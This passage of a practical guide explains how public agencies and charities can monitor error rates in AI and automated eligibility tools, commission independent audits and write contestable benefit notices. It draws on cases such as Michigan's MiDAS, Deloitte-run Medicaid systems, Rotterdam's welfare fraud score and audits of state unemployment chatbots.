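A contract may require the vendor to announce changes, but an office can also check for them by running the same 20 test cases every month. If a rule-based system's results differ from the previous month's, someone has changed the rules or the data. A language model's answers vary even when nothing has changed, so the reviewer looks for changes in meaning.

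When the outcome is rare, a small random sample of unflagged cases will often miss the families who were harmed. In the earlier example of 1,000 families, the risk score left 886 unflagged, and four of those faced serious harm. A random sample of 50 unflagged families would contain none of the four about 80% of the time. Whenever serious harm comes to light, the office can also look up the score the family had at the time.

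### Why complaints understate error

An office hears about an error only if the client recognizes it and thinks a complaint is worth the trouble. Suppose a chatbot gives 60 tenants a wrong answer in a month, 15 of them find out, and three complain. The office then hears of 5% of the errors. If next month's errors are harder to notice, complaints may fall while the chatbot gets worse. People rarely see the notes that a social worker keeps about them, so an AI note-taking tool could make serious errors without causing any complaints. Clients who speak little English or fear losing a service are also less likely to complain, so a fault that affects them most can stay hidden.

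The share of appeals that succeed probably overstates the error rate among all decisions, because people who are sure they are right are more likely to appeal. Even so, if most appeals succeed, the agency should check a random sample of the decisions nobody appealed.

### An alarm rule for 50 notes a month

Suppose an office samples 50 AI notes a month and usually finds errors in 4% of them, or two notes a month on average. By chance, some months will have none and others will have four or five. An alarm set to go off at three or more would do so in about a third of months even if the tool's error rate hadn't changed.

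If *n* is the number of notes, *p* the usual error rate and *k* the alarm level, the chance of an alarm when nothing has changed is

1 − Σ C(*n*, *i*) *pⁱ* (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 0 to *k* − 1.

A spreadsheet can calculate how often the alarm will sound. For an alarm at six errors, =1-BINOM.DIST(5,50,0.04,TRUE) gives 0.014, so the alarm sounds by chance in about 1.4% of months, or about once every six years. If the error rate rises to 12%, the alarm sounds in about 56% of months. The chance of catching the rise is 81% within two months and 92% within three.

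| Notes sampled a month | Errors expected at 4% | Alarm at | Sounds by chance | Catches a rise to 8% | Catches a rise to 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.7% | 7% | 21% |
| 50 | 2 | 6 | 1.4% | 21% | 56% |
| 100 | 4 | 9 | 1.9% | 41% | 86% |
| 200 | 8 | 15 | 1.5% | 64% | 99% |

Checking more notes catches more errors but takes a lot of time. At 45 minutes a note, checking 50 notes takes 37.5 hours. The team that writes 400 notes a month had planned to check 20 of them, and checking 50 would cut its monthly gain from 105 hours to about 83. Checking 200 would take 150 hours, more than the 133 hours the tool saves in the first place.

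The office also treats two months in a row with four or more errors as an alarm, which catches more without any extra reading. Over two months, the chance of catching a rise to 12% goes up from 81% to 90%, and the chance of catching a rise to 8% goes up from 37% to 51%. The chance of a false alarm goes up from 2.9% to 4.4%.

The rule depends on knowing the usual error rate, but a short test before launch gives only a rough estimate. If the true rate is 6%, an alarm set at six will go off by chance in about 8% of months, or about once a year. The office can recalculate the alarm level after three months, when it has checked 150 notes.

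None of this works well for a very small charity. A charity that checks five notes a month needs ten months to reach 50, so it would do better to ask clients to read and correct their own summaries.

### Deciding in advance when to pause

An alarm should lead to a second check, since it will occasionally be wrong. The office could check another 50 recent notes within a week and pause the tool if at least four contain errors. This rule would pause the tool about 14% of the time if the error rate hasn't changed, and about 87% of the time if it has risen to 12%.

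Some events should trigger a pause the first time they happen. One is a dangerous answer from a chatbot, because the chatbot has probably given it to other clients and no caseworker checks its answers before clients see them. Another is an unannounced change by the vendor, because nobody has tested the new version. The organization should also pause an eligibility system when staff find even one wrong rule.

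The office also needs a fixed limit, such as errors in 10% of notes over three months. An alarm based on the usual error rate detects only change, so a tool that was bad from its first day will never set it off.

An agency still has to pay benefits while its eligibility system is paused. It can let approvals continue, hold back denials and terminations, and keep current payments going until a person has reviewed each case.

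The manager should write down who can pause the tool, what staff will do without it and who decides when to restart it. The worker on duty should be able to switch off a chatbot without asking permission. Without a plan, the fallback may be gone by the time staff need it, as NEDA's helpline nearly was when the charity took its chatbot offline.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided who qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. It cost $47 million, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, and ran for nearly two years without active human oversight. Because of a major fault in importing data, it often accused people of fraud without all the information it needed.

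Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state fined some innocent people tens of thousands of dollars. It later reviewed some of the cases and found that the system had been wrong in 93% of them. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) covers accusations made between October 2013 and August 2015.

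The 93% figure covers only cases that the computer decided (Associated Press, 2017). The agency also reviewed about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). By May 2017, it had reversed about 47.5% of those it had looked at that year, a lower rate that still means nearly half of those accusations were wrong.

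The agency had warnings well before the 2016 review. Open Minds reports that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld, so anyone who had tallied the agency's lost appeals would have seen a serious problem. There should have been more appeals, but state auditors found that in 2014 the agency had not given accused people proper notice, which kept them from appealing in time. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that a local television station had also been covering innocent people accused of fraud for about a year before April 2016. In the fall of 2015, the agency said employees would start double-checking the system's findings.

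The Associated Press counted at least five critical state audits of the agency between 2011 and January 2017. These audits are weaker evidence of an early warning because some of their findings were about other matters, such as collecting money from employers.

A clerk could have found the problem by checking ten of the computer's accusations at random. If 93% of all the accusations were wrong, about nine of those ten would probably have been wrong too. But the clerk would have had to look beyond the data in MiDAS, for instance by calling the claimant and the employer, because the same incomplete data could easily have led to the same wrong answer.

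The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had finished its review by August 2017 and was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Bridge Michigan reports that the state agreed to sweeping reforms of the system that year. In the fall of 2022, about nine years after the first accusations, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action by people it had accused.

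### Wrongful denials in Deloitte-run Medicaid systems

Deloitte, the consulting firm Michigan chose to replace MiDAS, also runs the state's Medicaid eligibility system. Its contracts for that work have been worth about $768 million since 2006, according to KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled*. The investigation found that the system had denied coverage to some people with disabilities and put others in plans that cover very little.

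Marie Noon, who has a rare form of arthritis and takes eight medications a day, applied in August 2025 to a Medicaid program for disabled people who work. The state denied the application, citing the wrong income and stating that Noon was not disabled. Medicaid is supposed to count only half of what some people with disabilities earn. Noon's lawyer, Anastassia Kolosova, thinks the system used the wrong formula because it failed to register the disability, although the state already had that information. Noon paid hundreds of dollars for medicine and cut back on doctor's visits before the state approved the application in January 2026. Noon is a former bank manager and had a lawyer, but still wanted to give up several times. Kolosova's organization now gets two or three calls a month about denials from this program, but nobody knows how many people gave up without calling.

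A second problem came up in September 2024, when a lobbyist for mental health providers warned a Michigan official that the system was automatically enrolling people with disabilities in Plan First, which covers only sexual health and family planning. The state denied any problem until KFF Health News produced the lobbyist's email. It then acknowledged that since January 2025 the system has had to check every other kind of coverage before approving Plan First, but it maintains that it made the change "not to correct system errors". Deloitte told reporters that it had found "no system anomalies causing routine denials of Medicaid for people with disabilities".

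Tracking outcomes by group might have prompted someone to look sooner. Enrollment in the Medicaid category that includes people with disabilities fell 10% over about four years. Robert Sheehan, who then headed the mental health providers' association, found this unusual because people generally leave the category only when they die or recover. The state attributed the drop to several causes, including renewals after the pandemic and people moving to other coverage. Checking a random sample of people who had left would have shown how many still qualified.

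### The time and cost of repairs

Faults can take years to repair even after a state finds them. KFF Health News' *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions* documents several such cases.

| State | Problem | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | A fault blocked a woman's online application after she lost coverage | First repair after 10 months. The full request cost $522,455 and took over 3,500 hours |
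| Georgia | The system took back the wrong amounts from families it had overpaid, in some cases their entire benefit | Nearly two years to the target date for correcting every case. The fault may have affected more than 25,000 |
| Florida | Termination notices allegedly didn't explain the decision | First estimate of 28,000 hours, against 12,600 a year in the state's budget for changes |
| Texas | Staff used temporary workarounds while waiting for repairs | 45 in use in 2023, one of them nearly 14 years old |

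Much of the argument about cost is over whether a fault is a defect, which Deloitte repairs for free, or a change, which the state pays for. Kentucky paid for its repair, calling the problem a "limitation of the system rather than technical issues". In Florida, the system cut off some new mothers after two months instead of the 12 they were entitled to. A Deloitte manager testified that this was not a defect, but that the company had fixed it for free. Florida then reduced the scope of its request for work on notices, which lowered the estimate to 12,000 hours.

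A federal judge ruled against Tennessee in 2024 over its Deloitte-built system. The most Deloitte could earn from changes to the system rose from $103.6 million to $417 million in four years. The state replied that it doesn't pay vendors to fix their own errors, and that the money went to modernization and new federal requirements. A former Colorado official called paying Deloitte to correct its own mistakes a "perverse reward system". Colorado's contract now sets out how to deal with problems the contractor causes.

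Deloitte's main defence is that states own the systems, set the policies and direct the work. It also points out that millions of people get benefits through these systems every day. That's true, and the investigations rely mostly on individual cases, court records and documents, which can't establish an error rate. But KFF Health News cites a federal audit office's finding that system errors led Texas to end coverage for about 100,000 eligible people. Without comparable counts from other companies' systems, nobody can tell whether Deloitte's systems are worse.

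### What three senators recommended

In October 2025, four senators wrote to Deloitte and three other contractors about errors in these systems. One of the senators, Ron Wyden, accused the companies of profiting "when Americans don't get health care", KFF Health News reported. A year later Wyden, Elizabeth Warren and Raphael Warnock published an interim report.

EconoTimes' *Senate Democrats Seek Medicaid IT Penalties Ahead of 2027 Work Rule* (2026) describes the report's recommendations. Vendors would report their system errors every quarter and undergo independent audits. Their contracts and performance records would be public. Vendors would pay a penalty when a system failure wrongly ended someone's coverage, and would make repairs at no extra cost to the state.

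The senators also questioned a fifth company, Maximus, which replied that it does not build or run the core systems in question. None of the five supplied the contracts the senators asked for or said how many people their systems had referred as possibly ineligible. Deloitte replied that its pay does not depend on removing people from coverage. Conduent, another contractor, said it generally earns less when enrollment falls. Without the contracts, outsiders can't check either reply. The report also does not estimate how many people might lose coverage because of vendor errors under the new work requirement.

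Three members of the minority party made these proposals, and no agency has to follow them. A state can still require quarterly error counts and free repairs in its next contract. States have less reason to negotiate the price because the federal government pays 90% of the cost of developing these systems and 75% of the cost of running them.

### What to do when something goes wrong

Suppose a vendor updates a charity's AI note-taker in early March, and the new version often leaves medication out of its notes. The charity finds the fault in mid-April, when its monthly sample of notes contains six errors. By then staff have filed 500 notes written by the new version.

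The manager pauses the tool and saves the drafts, recordings and version number before the vendor changes anything. Otherwise the two sides may dispute where a bad answer came from, as NEDA and its vendor did.

The sample contains six of the affected notes, but if 12% of the 500 notes made since the update have errors, there are about 60. The charity can use the tool's logs to list all 500. Comparing them with their recordings would take 375 hours. Searching each transcript for medication and checking whether the note includes it might take 10 minutes per note, or 83 hours in all. Staff should start with clients who take dangerous drugs or are waiting for a decision. The charity will have to call any clients whose recordings it has already deleted.

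Fixing the tool doesn't correct the records it has already produced. Georgia installed a fix for its faulty deductions in February 2024, but needed a separate mass update to correct existing cases. The charity has to find everyone who received a copy of a wrong note, such as a hospital or court, send them a correction and ask them to confirm that they have replaced the old version. The charity should keep the original on file, clearly marked as wrong, in case someone needs to explain a decision based on it.

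The charity should contact every affected client, including those who never complained. A short letter or call can explain what was wrong, what the charity has corrected, and how to challenge any decision that relied on the note. An agency that has wrongly stopped a benefit should restore it first and complete the paperwork afterward. It should also check whether the same fault affected other people. Beverly Likens, the Kentucky woman whose online application the system blocked, got coverage back quickly with a lawyer's help, but the fault stayed in the system for months.

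The vendor needs a written report with the version, the dates and a few examples without names. The charity should ask when the vendor will fix the fault and whether other customers have it, but it shouldn't rely on the vendor to warn those customers. Deloitte handles problems state by state, and one of its executives told KFF Health News that a change in one state "likely has absolutely nothing to do with another state". Yet Deloitte built Tennessee's system partly from components of Georgia's, and Texas wrongly put a young woman with Down syndrome into a limited women's health plan much like the one in Michigan. To find other agencies that may have the same fault, a state can start with Blodnieks's *Medicaid Eligibility System Vendor Map*, which covers the companies behind state Medicaid systems. A charity can ask the vendor's user group, or the council that funds it, who else uses the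 product.

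## Getting an independent audit

An office can learn from monitoring that its tool makes too many errors, but often not why, or whether the tool treats some clients worse than others. An outside auditor, someone who neither sells nor uses the tool, may be able to find out, but that depends largely on what the auditor can see.

| What the auditor sees | A question this can answer | What usually stays unknown |
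|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Does the tool give the right answer to cases we make up? | Why it goes wrong, and how many real clients it has harmed |
| Documents and data | Does it use information it shouldn't, and which past cases did it get wrong? | Whether the running software matches the documents |
| The model itself | Which details about a person raise the score, and by how much? | How staff use the score, and whether the flags were right |

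Most tools don't justify paying for an audit. A charity with an AI note-taker will usually learn more by having two caseworkers test it on 60 cases. An audit makes more sense for an eligibility system or a risk score that affects many people, especially if staff can't evaluate it themselves or clients have reason to distrust the office's own evaluation.

Auditors seldom publish their fees, so a buyer has little to compare a quote with. Amsterdam's €35,000 payment to Deloitte over Smart Check is one of the few public figures. A buyer can still work out the most it should pay. If *q* is the chance that the auditor finds a serious fault the office has missed, *r* the chance that someone then fixes it, and *H* the harm the repair would prevent, the audit is worth about

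*q* × *r* × *H*.

Suppose a faulty rule would wrongly cut off 40 people a year, costing them $3,000 each, or $120,000 in all. If an audit has a 25% chance of finding such a fault, and the fault then has an 80% chance of being fixed, the audit is worth about $24,000. If the vendor controls repairs and the chance of a fix is only 20%, the audit is worth $6,000. An agency may therefore gain more by first securing the right to repairs in its contract.

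### Pennsylvania's benefits calculator

Some US states have an online calculator that uses a household's answers to a few questions to predict which benefits the household could get. As with a chatbot, a wrong "no" can stop a family from applying and leave no record. *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology* (Escher and Banovic, 2020) audited Pennsylvania's calculator, "Do I Qualify?", after the state refused to share the source code with the researchers.

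The researchers built 68,983 realistic households, mostly from census data, and wrote a program that typed each one into the website. A colleague trained in both law and computer science turned the benefit rules into code that gave the right answer for each household. The researchers then looked for the cause wherever the website's answer differed from the code's.

The website predicted that no household could get subsidized child care, but 3,198 qualified under the strictest reading of the rules. For SNAP, it missed between 497 and 5,874 eligible households, depending on how the researchers treated deductions that its questions didn't cover. It also predicted that a family of five with an income of $828,500 could get free or cheaper school meals, although the income limit was $55,815.

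Testing outputs can even reveal which rule a system gets wrong. In one household the parents earned $39,000 and their 16-year-old son earned $5,000. The website said the family earned too much for SNAP, but when a researcher changed the son's income to zero, it said they qualified. SNAP rules exclude a schoolchild's earnings, but the website was evidently counting them.

The audit could not show how many real families had given up after a wrong answer. It also depended on the researchers' own reading of the law, and they had to be careful because the state's cash assistance manual still described a program that had ended in August 2019. But much of the method works on a small scale. The researchers confirmed the child care fault by entering the details of ten eligible families by hand, which a benefits adviser could do in an afternoon, and all ten got the wrong answer.

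### Unemployment chatbots in 25 states

Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, used an even simpler method to test state chatbots that answer questions about unemployment benefits. They found chatbots in 25 states and asked each one how to file a claim, which documents to bring, and whether someone who quits a job for health reasons can qualify. They counted an answer as helpful if it addressed the question or linked to a page that did.

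Fourteen chatbots gave a helpful answer to the first question, eight to the second and six to the third. New York's chatbot, which had won an innovation award, answered none of the three. Georgia had announced that its chatbot identified requests correctly 99% of the time, but the chatbot couldn't say which documents a claimant needs. New Jersey's chatbot responded to that same question by saying that federal pandemic benefits had ended, which could make a claimant think there was nothing left to apply for.

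Most of these chatbots matched questions to prepared answers. Five appeared to use generative AI and did better, so the researchers gave them 11 harder questions.

| State | Right answers out of 11 | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Indiana | 10 | Required three job-search activities a week when the rule is two |
| Mississippi | 10 | Applied a minimum for one quarter's earnings to the whole year |
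| Florida | 9 | Concluded that $7,000 was less than 1.5 times $3,000 |
| Michigan | 7 | Stated the rule for which quarters count, then picked the wrong ones |
| South Dakota | 3 | Counted earnings from months after the person lost the job |

The chatbots did well on questions about reasons for quitting, even when the researchers included a false claim to mislead them, but struggled with dates and arithmetic. A user who sees several good answers has no reason to suspect the next one, and a satisfaction survey wouldn't reveal the problem.

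The audit's eleven questions are enough to show that South Dakota's and Indiana's chatbots differ in accuracy, but not whether Indiana's and Florida's do. A chatbot that gets 10 of 11 right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 59% to nearly 100%. The audit also doesn't compare the chatbots with human staff. Ho and colleagues point out that federal auditors tested staff on the tax authority's phone line in 1987 and found that 38% of answers were wrong or incomplete. By 2008 the error rate had fallen to 9%, though callers were waiting longer. Nobody has similar figures for unemployment call centers, which often put their newest staff on the phones.

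### Telangana's matching system

A system that people can't use directly is much harder to audit from outside. The Indian state of Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika to decide who qualifies for subsidized food, pensions and other help. It uses matching software from Posidex Technologies to link records of land, vehicles, electricity use and existing benefits.

The software has to determine whether "N Radha Murali Krishna" in one database and "N Radha Muralee Krishna" in another are the same person. It groups records that might match, scores how similar each pair is, and treats pairs above a threshold as one person. A wrong match can record someone else's car as belonging to a poor family, making them look too rich for food aid. As with a risk score, lowering the threshold produces more of these false matches.

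Al Jazeera reported in January 2024 that families had lost benefits this way. Amnesty International (2024) had spent the previous year trying to audit Samagra Vedika. It didn't expect to get access to the system, so it planned to buy access to EntityMatch, the general product Samagra Vedika is built on, and test it with records of invented people whose correct matches were known. Journalists and researchers had used India's right-to-information law to learn how the state's data was organized, which made it possible to design realistic records.

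The audit failed because access to EntityMatch cost too much. Amnesty International also warns that a buyer of such software may have to sign a confidentiality agreement. Officials had refused requests for the code, saying the company had rights over it, without considering whether the public interest outweighed those rights. Posidex did not reply to a summary of the findings before publication.

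Even a successful test might have been misleading, because the state could have set a different threshold from the one in the general product. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) recommends that auditors who test a copy of a chatbot also run a small test on the real one to confirm that the two behave alike, but Amnesty International had no way to run that second test.

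In Telangana, officials were supposed to be a check on the system. They had to look up its result before deciding, but could depart from it if they gave reasons and evidence, according to the Pulitzer Center, which supported Al Jazeera's reporting. Al Jazeera found offices that refused to overturn a result even when families brought proof. *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*, from South First, reports that the state kept using the technology. An official told South First that staff personally verify cases in which the system misses a genuine applicant, and that Al Jazeera had highlighted only one wrongful exclusion. Amnesty International, however, describes testimony from dozens of people.

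Auditors who can't get access to a system can sometimes work with the people it has affected. Spain's Interior Ministry declined requests for an audit of VioGén, which scores the danger a domestic violence victim still faces. The Eticas Foundation then worked with victims and published its own audit, according to *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024). Such an audit can document serious failures, but it can't measure the system's error rate because it starts with people the system may have failed.

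### What documents can reveal

When an agency publishes a system's rules, outsiders may be able to audit it without access to the software. Missouri published a proposed formula for deciding who gets Medicaid home care and invited comments. Policy analysts brought together people it might affect and worked through the rules. They found that 66% of those people would lose their care, and they also found apparent coding errors (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026, *Due Process on Hold*). The state did not hire a consultant to study the effects of an updated formula until three years later.

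A few published numbers can be enough to question a risk score. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) gives the values used in a score for possible misuse of student grants. The score multiplied a factor for type of education by the sum of two others, one based on age and one on distance from the parents' home. The education factor was 1.0 for students at universities of applied sciences and 1.2 for those on the lowest vocational courses. If the other two factors add up to 70, a student in the first group scores 70, or "high risk", and one in the second scores 84, or "very high risk". Anyone with the formula can ask why a vocational student of the same age, living just as far from home, deserves more suspicion.

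### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Few scores have had as much outside scrutiny as the one Allegheny County shows its child abuse hotline staff. According to *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), the county's preparations for launch included an ethical analysis by the researchers Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, and an independent evaluation of the score's impact followed. Other researchers obtained documents or case data and investigated their own questions.

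One group, led by Marissa Gerchick, examined the tool's design choices. The county's data system combines 21 sources, including public mental health services and jail bookings. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) summarizes the argument that using records of public services may direct more scrutiny at the poorer families who depend on them. Some of the records are also closely correlated with disability. The tool's creators reply that using this information can be justified if it makes predictions more accurate. Gerchick and colleagues answer that putting accuracy first is a value judgment, which others may reasonably reject. Counting errors can't settle that disagreement, but an audit can show the choice to people with the authority to change it.

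The disputes over race were partly about data. A 2022 study concluded that hotline staff reduced racial disparities that the score would have caused on its own. That April, county employees told the researchers that the county's internal analysis used a different dataset and prepared it differently. The researchers repeated their work with the county's data and reached the same main conclusion, which they published in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022).

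De-Arteaga and colleagues, who also studied how staff responded to wrong scores, compared investigations before and after the launch. The share of referrals that staff investigated fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. A score can be more unequal than the decisions of the staff who use it, even if those decisions become slightly more equal than before. An audit of only the score or only the decisions would have missed one of these results.

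The reviews did not settle the dispute over the tool. Justice Department lawyers have reportedly considered whether it discriminates against people with disabilities. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), which lists benefits cases by how much outsiders could see, describes that investigation as ongoing.

### Rotterdam's welfare fraud score

Rotterdam is a rare case where outsiders got full access to the system. From 2017 the Dutch city used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. Some investigators visited homes and reportedly counted toothbrushes. The consulting firm Accenture helped build the model and praised its "sophisticated data-driven approach" as an example to other cities, according to reporting republished by the Pulitzer Center. The city took over development in 2018.

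The city's own audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, reviewed the algorithm first. Its 2021 report, *Gekleurde technologie*, found that nobody could trace how the city had settled ethical questions, and that recipients couldn't properly see what part the algorithm had played in their investigation. It also warned that a variable such as low literacy could stand in for something else and bias the results. The city accepted all six recommendations and planned to hire an algorithm expert and create an advisory board (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2021).

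The city suspended the model that year, but accounts of why differ. In the Pulitzer Center version, the suspension was due to government-backed external auditors, while the city told reporters that its own checks had found bias it couldn't remove.

Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED then examined the model. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain that getting the material took nearly two years. They had asked dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam handed over its model file. The city refused to release the training data and sent charts instead, but the code behind the charts turned out to contain the data, without names or postcodes.

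The model used 315 pieces of information, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The reporters ran a paired test, scoring everyone in the dataset once as a man and once as a woman, and did the same for the other variables. Being a woman, a parent or young raised a person's score, as did having money problems or poor Dutch. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has found that selecting people by language is indirect discrimination by origin.

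The city's own evaluation had found the model only 50% more accurate than picking people at random. If random checks found fraud in 10 of every 100 people, for instance, checks on people the model flagged would find it in 15 of every 100. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the performance data, called it "essentially random guessing". The city had also written a script to test whether the model flagged some groups too often, but confirmed that it had not used the script.

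Even this audit had a large gap, because the reporters could not get data on whether investigators had found fraud in each group. They could show that the model gave women higher scores, but not that it was wrong about women more often. The model's training data also didn't represent all welfare recipients, because it covered only people the city had already investigated.

Rotterdam's director of income, Annemarie de Rotte, said the city had given the reporters "maximum insight" partly to learn from others. The audit office's second review, which the city council had requested, was much milder than the first, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*.

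The reporters' findings came out in 2023, two years after the city stopped using the model. Full access gave by far the best explanation of what the model did, but the earlier, less detailed review had already given the city grounds to stop. Nissewaard, a smaller Dutch municipality, also stopped on limited evidence. The research institute TNO examined Nissewaard's welfare algorithm, supplied by the company Totta Data Lab, and concluded that it was hard to check whether the company had met its obligations. According to a ministerial answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, TNO also found that the same input could produce different results. A buyer can test for this without help by entering the same input more than once.

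### Writing the audit question

"Is the tool fair?" is too vague for an auditor to answer. A better question names the people, the comparison and the decision that depends on the result:

> Among people who still qualified at their 2026 renewal, did the system end benefits more often for those with a disability? If so, we will suspend automatic terminations until the vendor fixes the cause.

The wording of the question also determines what access the auditor needs. To answer this one, the auditor needs the renewal records and someone to work out independently who qualified, but not the source code. Asking for the code would add months of negotiation and might not answer the question.

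The buyer and the auditor should agree on the dataset before the work begins, including which cases to leave out and why. Allegheny and its researchers discovered their differences over the data only after the analysis was finished. The auditor should also be able to question the tool's purpose, because an audit limited to technical questions can find no problems with a score that the agency shouldn't be using.

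### Who pays and who publishes

A vendor that pays for an audit can choose an easy question and withhold a bad result. A buyer that has publicly defended the tool also has a conflict of interest. Braun and colleagues note that agencies and companies are often reluctant to commission public audits because a bad result could hurt their reputation.

Before relying on an audit, a buyer should find out who paid for it, who chose its question, whether the auditor sells other services to the vendor, and who could stop publication. An audit the vendor paid for may still be useful if the auditor tested the same version on similar clients and published the method. When the buyer pays, it can agree to a fixed fee regardless of the result. The vendor can have two weeks to correct factual errors, but no power to block publication.

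Publishing an audit's results matters because other buyers may have the same product and could use the findings. The Electronic Privacy Information Center obtained contracts for fraud detection software from Pondera, a company owned by Thomson Reuters. Feathers (2023) reports in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that some of the contracts required tests of whether the software worked, but agencies resisted releasing the results or called them confidential. California stopped payment on 1.1 million unemployment claims that Pondera had flagged, and more than half turned out to be legitimate.

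The published audit should give the question, the tool's version, the dates, the method, the results and the vendor's reply. Before publication, someone should check the files for client data, including the code behind any charts, which is where Rotterdam accidentally released its data.

### Audits that changed nothing

An accurate audit can still have no effect. New York's MyCity chatbot was still giving unreliable answers nearly two years after reporters exposed it. The city also requires employers to get independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, but *Beyond Explanation* records that a comptroller's review in 2025 found gaps in how the city enforces that law. In Michigan, more than 30 legislators sponsored a bill in 2021 to have an independent expert audit the code of MiDAS, the state's system for detecting unemployment fraud, but the bill died in committee.

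The Dutch audits led to more action, probably because someone with authority over the tool had to respond. Rotterdam's audit office addressed its recommendations to the city's executive, which had to answer them, and the council later asked for a second review. A charity's board can do something similar by committing, before the audit starts, to decide in public on a set date whether to keep, change or stop using the tool.

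### Cheaper sources of help

University researchers carried out several of the audits described here. A law school clinic, where students handle real cases under supervision, can make up test households and work out the right answer for each. A statistics or social work department may take on a question as a student project. Researchers usually want data and the freedom to publish, and a charity can often offer both if it removes clients' identifying details and has the legal right to share the records. But a project may have to wait for the next term, so it suits a renewal decision next year better than an urgent complaint.

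Public auditors have legal powers that private auditors lack. The Dutch Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) wrote a framework for checking government algorithms and then applied it to nine of them in *Algoritmes getoetst*. An agency can copy such a framework for free. A charity can't hire a state or city auditor, but it can send one a short letter listing a few documented errors and suggesting an audit of the tool.

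Two agencies can also review each other's tools. Under a confidentiality agreement, each sends a caseworker to the other for two days to write test cases and check a sample of outputs against the files. This takes four days of staff time in total and gives each agency a reviewer who knows the work. Colleagues from a neighboring office may be too polite to criticize, so it helps to choose an agency that doesn't use the same vendor and to put the findings in writing.

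An organization with no partner can start with Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit* (2025), a guide for anyone investigating public-sector algorithms. It can also use Ho and colleagues' three-question approach.

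## Contesting decisions and enforcing the contract

Even if an audit shows that a tool is wrong, a client who lost a benefit still has to get it back. The client's appeal is separate from the buyer's claim against its vendor and from an advocate's challenge to the whole system.

| Dispute | What to ask for | Where | How long it can take |
|---|---|---|---|
| A client against a decision | A corrected decision, and benefits in the meantime | The agency's appeal process, then a tribunal or court | Weeks to a year |
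| A buyer against its vendor | A repair, money back, or a way out | The contract's dispute process, then a court | Months to ten years |
| A charity or advocate against an agency's system | Changes for everyone it affects | A regulator or a group lawsuit | Years |

Winning one of these disputes seldom settles the others. TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid program, restored coverage to several people who appealed, but the software faults that had cut them off remained. Some of them sued TennCare's director rather than Deloitte, which had built the system.

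### What a usable notice contains

A client can't contest a decision without knowing what it was and why the agency made it. In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee said that a notice ending benefits must state the action, the reason, the specific legal rule, and the right to appeal. When software makes the decision, the client also needs to know what data it used, how to correct that data, and whether benefits continue during an appeal.

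Until December 2022, TennCare's notices cited a 95-page set of rules instead of the specific rule that applied. More than 179,000 people received such a notice. The official in charge admitted that federal law required a specific citation, but TennCare had prioritized other changes to the system.

One of those people was Michael Hill, who qualified under a rule for adults disabled since before age 22. That rule ignores their Social Security income. In 2019 the new system put Hill in a different group, for which some of that income counts, and calculated that his income was too high. The notice didn't name the group. A later notice said "we looked at you for different kinds of coverage", so Hill's sister assumed that TennCare had considered the right rule. TennCare didn't put Hill in the right group until April 2020, 11 months after the first notice.

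The standard wording was "We looked at the facts we have for you", followed a sentence later by "But you don't qualify" and the citation. Here is a better notice, dated May 1, for an invented client with the same problem:

> Your Medicaid will end on May 21. We put you in the group for people who used to receive Supplemental Security Income. The income limit for that group is $950 a month, and our records show that you get $1,400 a month from Social Security. We applied section 8(3) of the eligibility rules. We have no record that you became disabled before age 22. If you did, you may still qualify, and you can call us or send any letter that shows when your disability began. If you disagree with our decision, you can appeal by phone, online or by post until June 10. If you appeal by May 21, you keep your coverage until we decide. If you then lose, we may ask you to repay the cost of your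 care. We may still accept a late appeal if you tell us that something outside your control, such as a letter that never came, made you late.

Hill's sister could have spotted the mistake in the third paragraph. The notice mentions the missing fact most likely to change the result. It doesn't go through all of Tennessee's more than 40 Medicaid eligibility groups, and the plaintiffs in the lawsuit did not establish that it must.

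A caseworker helping a client should appeal before the earlier date, even if the evidence isn't ready, because whether benefits continue depends on meeting that date. She can then request the data and the rule behind the decision and compare them with the client's papers. The constitutional duty to give notice applies to US government agencies, not most charities, but a charity that turns someone away from its housing list can use the same layout for its notice.

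### Tennessee's Medicaid system in court

The Tennessee system also merged unrelated families. It combined DiJuana Davis's household with another that had the same case number and gave it the wrong address. TennCare sent its requests for information there, got no reply, and in August 2019 ended coverage for Davis and five children. Davis had to miss an operation that TennCare had already approved.

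TennCare then made such mistakes hard to appeal. It generally rejected late appeals from people who reported never receiving a notice, unless they had other evidence. It also closed appeals it thought did not raise a "valid factual dispute". One mother told TennCare that she had not received its letter, and that two of her children should have coverage because the rest of the family did. TennCare closed the children's appeals without a hearing.

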